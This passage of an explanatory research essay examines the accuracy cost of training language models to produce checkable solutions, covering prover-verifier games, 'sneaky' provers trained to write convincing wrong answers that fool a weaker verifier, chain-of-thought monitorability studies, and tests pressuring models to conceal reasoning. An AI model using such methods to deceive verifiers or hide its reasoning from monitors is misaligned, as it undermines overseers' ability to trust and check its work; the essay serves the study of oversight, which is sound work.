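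The legibility tax was largest when the requirement ruled out the model's most accurate method, such as working through a Ukrainian problem in English, or when the reward gave little or no weight to correctness. It was close to zero when the model could meet the requirement without changing how it solved the problem, for instance by writing out the intermediate steps or choosing the option its reasoning had favored. The language requirement reduced accuracy more on harder problems.

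The experiments with no legibility tax also had weaker requirements. A wrong solution can be in fluent Japanese, agree with its own conclusion and proceed in a straight line, so none of these rewards makes errors easier to catch. The 2024 experiment and Kim and Lee's version of it trained against deliberately misleading solutions, and their taxes were about 20 and 35 points, larger than any in the table. They used other models and training procedures, so the soundness requirement may not explain the larger taxes. But no experiment in the table shows that a model can meet that requirement without losing accuracy.

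## Why accuracy is lost, and how much of the loss is avoidable

The 2024 experiment found a tax of about 20 percentage points, but a theorem in the same paper implies that there should be none. The theorem models checkability training as a game. The verifier first commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the prover then writes whatever earns the most reward in each role. The game is at equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing its strategy. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a verifier and a prover are at equilibrium exactly when they satisfy both conditions for checkability, completeness and soundness. Their version of completeness requires a correct, accepted solution to every problem, so at equilibrium the helpful prover is always right, and a model trained only for correctness could do no better.

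### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that any correct solution earns the helpful prover more reward than any incorrect one, and that among correct solutions, a higher verifier score earns more. It also assumes that the prover can be any function that assigns a solution to each problem. These two assumptions are enough to guarantee accuracy. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution for that problem and changing nothing else, so it would not be at equilibrium.

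A real model can't simply switch to the right answer whenever that would earn more reward. It has to learn how to find the answer, and even the 2024 model trained for correctness alone solved only about 80 percent of the problems.

Another assumption, that the verifier makes no mistakes at equilibrium, appears only in the proof. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem, justify the assumption by saying that a verifier with no errors exists, "namely, a perfect classifier". But a perfect classifier could ignore the working and compare the last line with a list of right answers. It would accept a bare "45" as the age of Shawna's father. The theorem therefore holds even if nobody writes a legible solution. Kirchner and colleagues have in mind a weaker verifier that can't solve the problems without the prover's help, but their theorem doesn't include that limit.

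That limit would cause an unavoidable tax. Suppose the verifier can't tell any argument for a problem's right answer from the best arguments for wrong ones. The prover can either give the right answer and have it rejected, or not give it. Kim and Lee's version of completeness rules out the first option, because the verifier must accept every correct solution the prover writes. A fully checkable prover therefore loses every problem of this kind that a correctness-trained model would have solved. If 5 of the 20 points lost in 2024 were on such problems, better training could recover the other 15, but it could make up for the 5 only by solving problems that the correctness-trained model had missed.

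The avoidable part of the accuracy loss could come from the training method or from requiring the prover to find an answer and prove it in the same text.

### Losses from the training method

The reward that Kirchner and colleagues used for their main results breaks the theorem's rule that correctness comes first. They call it signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the verifier scores each of them. Let $V'(z)$ be the score of solution $z$ minus the batch average, let $c$ be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not, and let $h$ be 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. The reward is

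$$R(z)=\begin{cases}(2c-1)(2h-1)\,V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores above the average gets a reward equal to the difference, and an incorrect one gets the negative of that difference. Every solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct.

The table shows an invented batch of four helpful solutions with an average score of 0.5. The last column gives the rewards under correctness-gated convincingness, an alternative the researchers also tried. A correct helpful solution receives its verifier score, and an incorrect one receives a fixed penalty of −2.

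| Solution | Correct? | Verifier score | Compared with average | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 1.3 |
| B | No | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −2 |
| C | Yes | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1 | 0.1 |
| D | No | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1 | −2 |

Under the signed relative reward, the wrong solution B gets a higher reward than the correct solution C. Reinforcement learning generally makes a solution more likely if its reward is higher than expected. If the expected reward is this batch's average of −0.375, training would make B slightly more likely and C less likely. The correctness-gated reward would have the opposite effect, because its average of −0.65 is below C's reward and above B's.

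Solution A, which is both correct and convincing, is still the best under either reward, so the signed relative reward matters most on problems where the model rarely writes anything like A. It also gives the largest penalties to the most convincing wrong solutions. A wrong solution that scored 1.5 above average would get −1.5.

Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because the correctness-gated one, which fits the theorem better, worked worse in practice. With the correctness-gated reward, the number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier should have risen, but it fell from round 1 to round 3 and started to rise only from round 5. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. A very small model could also distinguish the two roles throughout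 training with this reward, not just in the early rounds, which supports this explanation. They add that they may have chosen poor settings for the correctness-gated reward or stopped after too few rounds.

Using one network for both the helpful and the sneaky prover may also have reduced accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the helpful prover's accuracy slipped late in each round because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to get answers wrong. Kim and Lee saw a similar decline when they reproduced the method. Their translator, which rewrites another model's solution, also used one network for an honest role and a sneaky one, but in its honest role it learned to keep the original answer almost every time. Sharing a network therefore doesn't always harm the honest role, but a prover that has to solve the problem might still lose accuracy, because finding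 an answer is much harder than copying one.

A fairly simple experiment could measure both effects. Researchers could freeze the verifier from the last round and train new helpful provers against it, with no sneaky role, for as long as the correctness-only model was trained. One prover would use the signed relative reward and another the correctness-gated one. The difference in their accuracy would show how much of the loss comes from the reward. A third prover that also played the sneaky role would show the effect of sharing a network. The problem with the correctness-gated reward might matter less here, because it arose while the verifier was still learning. The researchers would have to check that the frozen verifier still caught the new provers' mistakes, since a prover can learn to exploit a verifier that no longer improves.

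Better methods could probably remove most of this loss, because legible solutions don't require a shared network or a reward that favors convincing mistakes. Training for the two goals in separate stages can also help, as it did for REMUL.

### One text for finding and proving

Finding an answer can take much more writing than proving it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order finds that 89 works on the 24th division. The proof is one line, 89 × 97 = 8,633. A model that is allowed to write only the proof has to guess the factors without any working. If it writes out all 24 divisions, the checker has to read 23 failures that add nothing to the proof.

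The correctness-only model tended to solve each problem in several ways, which could have helped it find answers. If three attempts are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, at least two will agree on the right answer about 90 percent of the time. A prover that keeps only one attempt for clarity loses that gain. The real gain would be smaller, because attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent.

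Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that restricting a model's text can reduce the range of problems it can solve. They studied constrained decoding, which blocks any next word or symbol that would break a required format. One example is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. If the model may write only a single 0 or 1, it has a fixed number of computing steps between reading the question and answering, however large the network is. No model of this kind can solve every case, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different are in fact the same. A suitable model can solve every case if it is allowed to write intermediate steps before its answer. In experiments on symbolic reasoning, a method that let models reason freely and then enforced the format was up to 10 points more accurate than the alternatives.

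This proof supports the claim that a format can reduce accuracy if it leaves no room for the intermediate steps a model needs. It doesn't establish a legibility tax, because a legible solution has room for those steps.

Later evidence suggests that researchers have often blamed the constraint for losses with other causes. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested ten models and found that most of the apparent loss came from comparing different prompts and output formats. They also proved that a constraint on the final answer can't reduce accuracy if the reasoning stays the same and the constraint permits the right answer. For an answer that is a single symbol, the argument is short. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and let $Z$ be the total probability of all permitted answers. Blocking the others changes the probability of the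 right answer to

$$\frac{p}{Z} \ge p$$

because $Z$ is at most 1. If a model gives the right number 60 percent of the time, a wrong number 30 percent and something other than a number 10 percent, then allowing only numbers raises its accuracy to 0.6/0.9, or about 67 percent.

This guarantee doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues show that such a constraint can help or hurt, depending on whether it mainly removes bad or good reasoning, and that the effect is generally impossible to predict. Checkability training puts pressure on the reasoning whenever the same text must serve as both working and proof.

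One of their comparisons comes close to testing this. Six models had to join the last letters of several names. In one version, they wrote their reasoning in JSON, a structured data format. In the other, they reasoned freely and another model wrote the final answer. Four of the six were 13 to 21 points more accurate when they reasoned freely, one was about equally accurate either way, and one was 6 points worse. The model that wrote the final answers was larger than any of the six, which may have helped, and some results with JSON varied by more than 20 points between prompts and runs. This suggests that a separate space for reasoning can help, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

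Researchers could isolate this loss by repeating checkability training but giving the prover a private space to work in before it writes its solution. The verifier would see only the solution, and the network, roles and reward would stay the same, so any gain in accuracy would come from the private space. Kim and Lee suggest a version of this for future work. They acknowledge that their prover had no chain of thought before its proof, and that this might have been another main cause of its 34.7-point tax. They instead used separate models for solving and explaining, which kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. But this also changed the reward and the prover's task, so their result can't show how much of the tax came from using one text both to solve and to explain.

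Letting the prover work in private could in principle remove this loss completely, because its search could be messy and it would show only the proof. The checker would know less about how the model found its answer, which matters for some purposes but not for checking whether the answer is right.

### Right answers without a checkable argument

In Kirchner and colleagues' example of recognizing a face, training people to explain themselves more clearly would not help much, because words don't easily convey the information a stranger needs.

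Some mathematical claims raise a similar difficulty. A checker can confirm that a route through 50 cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometers by adding up the distances, but there is no known way to give a short proof in every case that a route is the shortest possible. A powerful solver might find the best route and be unable to prove to a weak verifier that it is the best.

This probably contributed little to the 2024 result, though the exact amount is unknown. Nearly all grade-school problems can be solved correctly in a few lines of arithmetic. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size might still have been unable to check some of those lines. The smallest verifier that Kirchner and colleagues tried led to weak provers. They suspected it might have been unable to check solutions at all, but they could not rule out poor training settings.

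Most of the 20-point tax was therefore probably avoidable. The evidence for this is indirect, and it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the training method and how much from using one text for two purposes. On harder problems, more of the tax might be unavoidable.

A direct measurement would start with problems that the correctness-trained model solves. For each one, researchers would collect many different correct solutions, including some written by people, and train an attacker to write the most convincing wrong solution. If the verifier scored the wrong solution above every correct one, the problem would count as uncheckable for that verifier. The count could be too high if the researchers missed a clearer correct solution, or too low if a stronger attacker could have found a more convincing wrong one.

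Training the prover better can't recover these problems, but giving the verifier more ability, more time, or the chance to ask questions might. Kirchner and colleagues propose making training more efficient through several rounds of exchange between prover and verifier. Complexity theory gives another reason to try this, since a limited verifier that can ask questions can check some claims that have no known short written proof.

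### Whether accuracy and readability must conflict

Researchers argued about a similar trade-off, between accuracy and interpretability, long before language models wrote long solutions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that the two must conflict. She considers a model interpretable if people can follow its own rules, such as a short list of conditions.

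Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses
- anyone with more than three earlier offenses

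On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more.

Rudin explains such cases with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about as well as the best one. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that random noise in the outcomes helps create large Rashomon sets. Noise makes complicated models less reliable on new data, so analysts use simpler ones. A larger share of those simpler models perform about equally well.

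The argument is weaker for mathematics. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, applies it to noisy problems, such as predicting arrests, where two people with the same record can have different outcomes. Rudin says computer vision and language lack this noise, and accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate there. School mathematics problems lack it too, because each has one right answer. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, likewise finds no evidence of a general trade-off, but excludes the calculation of deterministic functions from that claim.

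On the other hand, legibility is a weaker requirement than Rudin's. Rudin wants the whole model to be simple, whereas a model that nobody understands can still produce a legible solution. A mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, and only one of them has to be readable. A legible solution therefore probably exists, but the model still has to be trained to find it.

Rudin also warns against blaming the interpretability requirement for an algorithm's failings. In a 2001 paper that Rudin discusses, the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Breiman was judging trees built by CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses one split at a time and never searches for the best tree overall. Newer algorithms find small trees that predict much better. The same objection applies to the 2024 tax, which measures what one training method achieved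 rather than the best any legible prover could do.

In some settings, though, researchers have proved that a readable rule must give a worse result. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how to divide data points into groups of similar points. In the 2-medians version, there are two groups, each with a center, and the goal is to minimize the total distance from the points to their groups' centers. Distance here means the sum of the differences in each coordinate. The readable rule compares one coordinate with a threshold, for instance putting everyone under 40 in one group and everyone else in the other.

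For data with $d$ coordinates, they construct $2d$ points. Half have a 0 in one position and 1 everywhere else, with the 0 in a different position each time. The other half are the negatives of these. For this data set, every threshold rule satisfies

$$\text{cost of the threshold rule} \ge \left(2-\frac{1}{d}\right)\times\text{cost of the best grouping}$$

With three coordinates, the first group is (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the second is (0, −1, −1), (−1, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, 0). The best centers are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Every point is at distance 1 from its center, so the cost is 6. Both groups have a 0 in every coordinate, so no threshold on a single coordinate can separate the groups. The best threshold puts one point in the wrong group, which raises the cost to 10, or 5/3 of the minimum. With more coordinates the ratio approaches 2, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove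 that for any data, some threshold rule costs at most twice the minimum.

Dividing data into more groups with a series of thresholds can cost more. For $k$ groups, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that the best such rule costs at most

$$1 + \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

times the minimum, which is about 3.8 times for ten groups. They also construct data sets that come close to this limit when $k$ is large. These are worst cases, and practical data often allow much better results. But even when a cheap set of thresholds exists, it can be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best one for every data set, unless a famous conjecture in computer science (that P and NP differ) is false.

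The clustering proofs don't contradict Rudin, who argues only that accurate, readable models often exist. They also apply to one very restricted kind of rule. In the example with three coordinates, each point's coordinates add up to 2 in the first group and −2 in the second. A person can check whether a total is positive or negative as easily as they can apply a threshold, and this rule reproduces the best grouping exactly. The extra clustering cost of 4 is unavoidable only if the checker can't add three coordinates and has to rely on one.

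## Whether the tax shrinks with model size and computing power

No published study appears to have measured the legibility tax across provers of different sizes. Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier but not of the prover. Kim and Lee later found a larger tax, but they used different models and a different training setup, so the two results don't form a trend.

To measure the effect of size, researchers would train provers of several sizes, each once for correctness alone and once for checkability, and compare the two accuracies at each size. The choice of problems would matter a great deal. If $a_L$ is the checkable prover's accuracy in percent, then

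$$\text{tax} \le 100 - a_L$$

because the correctness-trained model can't score above 100. A large model that solves 97 percent of grade-school problems legibly can lose at most 3 points. On an easy enough test, the tax is bound to shrink as models grow, so the useful comparison is on problems that the larger models still find hard.

### The gap between prover and verifier

Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover the same and trained it against verifiers of different sizes, measured by pretraining compute.

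| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | Result of checkability training |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training; weak provers with poor legibility |
| One thousandth to about a sixtieth | Much the same course of training throughout |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility; the verifier did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's writing stopped making sense. On the problem about the age of Shawna's father, it wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations", began counting dollars, and answered 385 instead of 45. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this limited can't check solutions at all. They explain the result for the equal-sized verifier differently, arguing that a sneaky prover that closely resembles the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes, which makes it harder for the verifier to become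 robust.

With an equal-sized verifier, the prover stayed accurate but its solutions were hard to follow, so this result does not show that the tax disappeared. The evidence from human readers here comes from the less reliable pilot study.

Training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for one a thousandth of the prover's size, then used the same mix for the other verifiers. The runs at both extremes also had rounds of 8,000 steps, whereas the main run ended each round once the sneaky solutions were convincing enough. The researchers accept that better settings might have helped, but suspect the difficulties are real.

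Between the extremes, a larger verifier was harder to fool. After the first round, separate attackers given 8,000 steps found no way to fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for its verifier score, larger verifiers also led to higher peak accuracy. This is weak evidence that a better checker could reduce the tax, but that form of training didn't clearly make solutions easier for people to judge.

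These results don't show what would happen if the prover grew and the verifier stayed the same. If the prover's compute increased tenfold, a verifier that had been a thousandth of its size would be a ten-thousandth. If the smallest verifier failed because it was too weak to follow grade-school arithmetic, a larger prover needn't cause the same problem. If it failed because it was too small relative to the prover, verifiers would have to grow along with provers. Kirchner and colleagues changed only the verifier, so its ability and its size relative to the prover changed together. Training a larger prover against a verifier that had worked would help distinguish the two explanations.

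### Smaller models that reason for longer

In an experiment on monitorability published in December 2025, OpenAI varied the size of the model doing the reasoning. It had reasons to expect that a larger model could be either harder or easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can take place inside the network, where a monitor can't read it. But a small model might be bad at using its chain of thought.

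OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger model that reached the same capability by reasoning briefly. It trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave each one reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model thinks, and plotted monitorability against capability at each level. It measured capability as the average pass rate on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and competitive programming. To compare models at equal capability, it interpolated between the measured levels.

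The monitorability tax is the price of making that switch. The invented figures below show how to read it from such a plot.

| Choice | Computing power per answer | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 unit | 60% | 0.50 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 4 units | 68% | 0.60 |
| Smaller model, much longer reasoning | 4 units | 65% | 0.75 |

Replacing the large model's brief reasoning with the smaller model takes three more units of computing power. If the developer instead used those units to let the large model think for longer, its capability would be 68 percent. Compared with that option, the smaller model's capability is 3 points lower and its monitorability is 0.15 higher. OpenAI's summary describes this trade as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

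OpenAI trained each model only once, and the "medium" one was noticeably out of line with the rest, possibly by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, and a small model that writes a very long chain of thought may take longer to answer. Guan and colleagues, in the accompanying paper, generally used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor, so the results are weak evidence about what a much smaller checker could follow.

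The experiment measured monitorability rather than checkability, but it is relevant to the legibility tax because a checker also depends on how much of the work appears in the text. Suppose a small model needs ten written steps to solve a problem and a large one needs three. To give a weak checker the same help, the large model would have to write seven steps it didn't need. That would take more computing power, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

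Extra computing power can also help after a model has answered. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint, and gave the monitor the new chains of thought. Monitorability improved, especially when the original reasoning had been brief. The original answer stays the same, so this can't make it less accurate. A checker could similarly ask for a missing step, although OpenAI didn't test that.

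### Hidden and written computation

If larger models are harder to monitor because they do more work inside the network, adding hidden computation to a model of fixed size should also make it harder to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this with models that run their layers several times for each token, which lets researchers increase hidden computation without adding parameters. Going from four loops to eight barely changed average monitorability in a 2.6-billion-parameter model (74.7 to 74.8 percent) and reduced it slightly in a 1.4-billion-parameter one (73.5 to 71.3 percent).

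The average stayed steady, but results on individual tasks changed a lot. For the larger model, monitorability rose from 57 to 71 percent on health tasks and fell from 65 to 51 percent on science tasks. In tests that pressured the models to conceal their reasoning, more loops made them less monitorable on logic, science and engineering tasks. Hidden computation therefore doesn't reduce monitorability on every task, but it might make it easier for a model to hide its reasoning.

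The effect may depend on whether the model can solve the task without writing out its steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, studied this with a puzzle about four boxes, each holding a letter. Swapping the contents of the first two boxes, for example, changes A, B, C, D to B, A, C, D. The model had to follow between 2 and 24 swaps and write the full order after each one. Xin then replaced one written order with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model carried on from the wrong order, its answer depended on the written steps.

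The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16 to 18 percent of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model did so 97 to 100 percent of the time. Much of the difference arose because small models often couldn't do the puzzle. But even on problems where the smallest model's own steps had been right, it followed the altered step only 39 to 44 percent of the time.

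Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance on four or more swaps. With only two swaps, however, accuracy without written steps rose from 9 percent for the smallest fully trained Qwen3 model to 58 percent for the largest. Larger models may be able to do more short calculations without writing them out. Xin uses this to explain why more capable models tended to be less monitorable on another test, MonitorBench. Written steps may be redundant unless the model needs them to do the task, in which case the answer depends on them.

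This suggests that correctness-only training would preserve written steps on long calculations, because the model needs them, but might lose the short steps that a weak checker still needs. Xin's experiment doesn't test this directly. Its prompt told the models to write every step and showed them how, so the results don't show what they would have written otherwise. The puzzle is also very artificial, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

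### Larger and smaller models from the same family

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose linked less legible reasoning to both larger models and harder questions. If both patterns hold, they would reinforce each other, because people tend to give larger models harder questions.

The finding about size needs a better test. R1, one of the large models in the study, wrote much more legibly on a different company's servers, so a server fault could explain the apparent effect of size. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* shows no similar pattern in its ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both scored so close to the maximum that the ratings could have missed a real difference.

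Roytburg and colleagues tested three pairs of models from the same families. The table gives their transfer utility, which is higher when weak models could make better use of their reasoning.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Science: larger, smaller | Law-school logic: larger, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 120 and 20 | 50.3%, 50.9% | 44.1%, 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 and 12 | 47.4%, 50.1% | 44.6%, 46.0% |
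| Qwen3 | 8 and 4 | 56.0%, 52.7% | 44.9%, 49.1% |

The larger model did worse in four of the six comparisons, but no difference exceeded 5 points. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

The difference was clearer when weak models had to find naturally occurring mistakes in mathematics. They scored 0.63 out of 1 on reasoning from the smaller GPT-OSS model and 0.47 on reasoning from the larger one. They scored 0.83 on the larger model's reasoning when another model had inserted the mistakes, so the larger model's own mistakes seem to have been harder to find. However, the natural mistakes came from difficult problems, and the two GPT-OSS models didn't necessarily fail on the same ones.

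### Better explanations and harder problems

On a fixed set of problems, there are good reasons to expect the tax to fall as the prover gets larger. A larger prover could in principle write any solution that a smaller one can, so it need not lose accuracy on problems the smaller one already solves legibly. It may also be better at finding a simple argument and anticipating where a reader will get lost.

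*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) gives some support to this view. DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs and find problems in its own reasoning, alternating between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proofs. The model performed strongly on competition mathematics, which is much harder than the grade-school problems used in 2024. Training against a verifier can therefore produce a capable model, but measuring the tax would require comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained only for correct answers.

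The main argument against a shrinking tax is that people will use stronger models for harder problems, whose solutions may be harder to check. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both writers and checkers of solutions to more than 4,400 problems. Checkers recognized correct solutions less often on harder problems, and they caught fewer mistakes when a stronger model had written the solution. Problem difficulty alone had no consistent effect on how many mistakes they caught, so harder problems don't seem to fully explain why stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch.

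Harder problems threatened completeness (accepting correct solutions), and stronger writers threatened soundness (rejecting wrong ones). With strong writers, or on very easy or very hard problems, using GPT-4o as the checker sometimes helped little more than using a 7-billion-parameter model. But Zhou and colleagues didn't train the writers to be checkable or the checkers to resist deception, so checkability training might overcome these difficulties.

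Checkers can improve without growing as fast as provers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines the judgments of many weak verifiers. With models of about 8 billion parameters, it came within 1.6 percent of the majority-vote result of 70-billion-parameter models. OpenAI found that a weak monitor did better when it reasoned for longer, and that it improved faster when it could read the chain of thought. DeepSeek used more computing power for checking as proofs became harder to verify, and trained its verifier on the results without human labels.

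Some ways of using extra computing power help more than others. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on finding mistakes in individual steps of very difficult mathematics. Running GPT-OSS-20B many times with brief reasoning had little effect and worked less well than running it with long reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because a checker has to work through the steps in order. Weaver's success is compatible with this, since it combines different verifiers to choose between whole solutions.

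Both sides could be right, because one argument is about a fixed set of problems and the other is about harder ones. If the tax fell with prover size on a fixed set that still challenged the largest model, that would support the view that stronger models explain themselves better. To test the effect of harder problems, researchers could give each prover problems that it solves about 80 percent of the time after correctness-only training. If the tax then stayed level or rose with prover size, that would mean the added difficulty was canceling out the improvement in explanation.

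Testing whether the verifier's ability limits the prover's accuracy would require two versions of the experiment, one with a verifier of fixed size and one with a verifier that grows in proportion to the prover. If the tax rose with prover size only when the verifier stayed fixed, the verifier would be the limiting factor, and developers could reduce the tax by improving it. A better verifier would be less help to people who check solutions unaided, since their ability doesn't grow with the models.

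## Separating a solver from an explainer

An obvious way to reduce the legibility tax is to write one text to find the answer and another to prove it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this in 2024 but didn't try it. Developers would train one model to reach correct answers by any reasoning that worked, then train a second model to turn that reasoning into a justification people could read. Legible answers might then be only slightly less accurate, or no less accurate at all, so the tax the researchers measured might overstate how much accuracy has to be lost.

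They also left the solver's chain of thought alone for a safety reason. Rewarding a chain of thought for how it looks to a verifier might teach a model to hide its intentions. If the reward applies to a separate translation instead, it creates no such incentive to change the original reasoning.

Kim and Lee published a small test of the idea in February 2026. Their design made it nearly certain that the translated solutions would be as accurate as the solver's, but the experiment did not show whether the translations were easier to check.

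### The decoupled game

The decoupled prover-verifier game starts from a finished solver, whose weights never change. For each problem $x$ the solver has written a solution $s$, which may be wrong. The game has three players:

- The faithful translator $\tau$ sees the problem and the solver's solution, and writes a step-by-step proof of the solver's answer.
- The sneaky translator $\tau'$ also sees the correct answer $y$, and writes a convincing proof of a different one.
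- The verifier $v$ sees the problem and a proof, but not the solver's working, and estimates the probability that the proof's answer is correct.

The two translators are the same network with different instructions. The sneaky one is given the correct answer so it can avoid that answer without first solving the problem.

As before, let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if proof $z$ has the right final answer and 0 if not. The verifier loses utility whenever its score differs from the truth:

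$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,l(v(x,\tau(s)),\,c(x,\tau(s))) + l(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,c(x,\tau'(s,y)))\,\big]$$

Here $l$ is a loss that is 0 when the score is exactly right and positive otherwise. For the translators, let $f(s,z)$ be 1 if proof $z$ keeps the solver's answer and 0 if it changes it. Their joint utility is

$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(v(x,\tau(s)),\,f(s,\tau(s))) + r(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,1-c(x,\tau'(s,y)))\,\big]$$

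As in the 2024 theorem, the reward $r$ puts fitting the assigned role first and the verifier's score second.

The important change from the 2024 game is $f$. The faithful translator is rewarded for agreeing with the solver, even when the solver is wrong, whereas the helpful prover was rewarded for being correct.

This is also why Kim and Lee had to drop correctness from the definition of completeness. If a solver is right 57 percent of the time, a translator that keeps its answers will be wrong 43 percent of the time, however well it writes. Under the 2024 definition, the translator could never be both faithful and complete.

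With that change, Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game's equilibria correspond exactly to faithful translators and verifiers that are complete and sound. The proof uses the same idealized assumptions as the 2024 theorem and a similar argument, with agreement in place of correctness. The verifier must be sound because if it gave some wrong proof a score above 0, the sneaky translator would switch to that proof, and the verifier would get less utility than one without errors.

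The proof adds a case in which the solver gives a wrong answer. The faithful translator then has to argue for that answer, which is the same job the sneaky translator has. At equilibrium the verifier rejects both, so someone who couldn't solve the problem would learn from the verifier whether to believe the solver.

Any accuracy has to come from the solver's own training, because the theorem doesn't guarantee how often the solver is right. For example, a solver that is always wrong, a translator that copies its answers and a verifier that rejects all of them together satisfy every condition of the theorem.

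### Training and the practical reward

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B, a chat model from 2023, for the solver and the translators, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They took 16,000 grade-school problems from an enlarged version of GSM and gave half to the solver and translators and half to the verifier. The training went as follows:

1. They trained the solver for correct answers alone, then sampled 16 of its solutions to each problem.
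2. They trained a verifier on proofs by the untrained translators, labeled by whether the final answer was right.
3. They trained the translators against that verifier with reinforcement learning. Training stopped when the sneaky proofs scored higher on average than the faithful proofs of correct answers, or after eight passes through the data.
4. They trained a fresh verifier on proofs from every round so far. Each round counted twice as much as the one before, so the latest supplied just over half of the mixture.
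5. They returned the translators to their original weights and repeated the last two steps, for eight rounds in all.

The reward in step 3 is not the one in the theorem. For each solution and role, the translator writes four versions. The verifier's scores for the four, expressed as log-odds, are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $v'$ is the rescaled score, a faithful translation earns

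$$R=\begin{cases}-2 & \text{if it changes the solver's answer or } v'\le 0\\ v' & \text{if it keeps the answer, } v'>0 \text{ and the solver was right}\\ -v' & \text{if it keeps the answer, } v'>0 \text{ and the solver was wrong}\end{cases}$$

In the theorem, a more convincing translation of the same answer always gets a higher reward, but in practice, if the solver was wrong, a more convincing translation gets a larger penalty. The translator isn't given information about whether the solver was right, so it could avoid the penalty only by detecting something doubtful in the solver's working.

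The penalty is weaker than it looks, as an invented batch of four translations shows. All four keep the solver's answer.

| Translation | Verifier's log-odds | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| B | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| C | −1 | −0.63 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −2 | −1.26 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver was wrong, the mildly convincing B does best, but the very convincing A still does better than C or D. A would beat them in any batch of four, because a rescaled score can't exceed $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, and every unconvincing translation gets −2. The average reward in the last column is −1.47, so training would make both A and B more likely. The translator still learns to argue for the solver's mistakes, though less forcefully than it might, and the verifier has to catch those mistakes.

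Under the signed relative reward from 2024, a convincing wrong solution could earn more than an unconvincing right one. The practical reward avoids this fault because changing the solver's answer never earns more than keeping it.

### Why the accuracy was almost certain to survive

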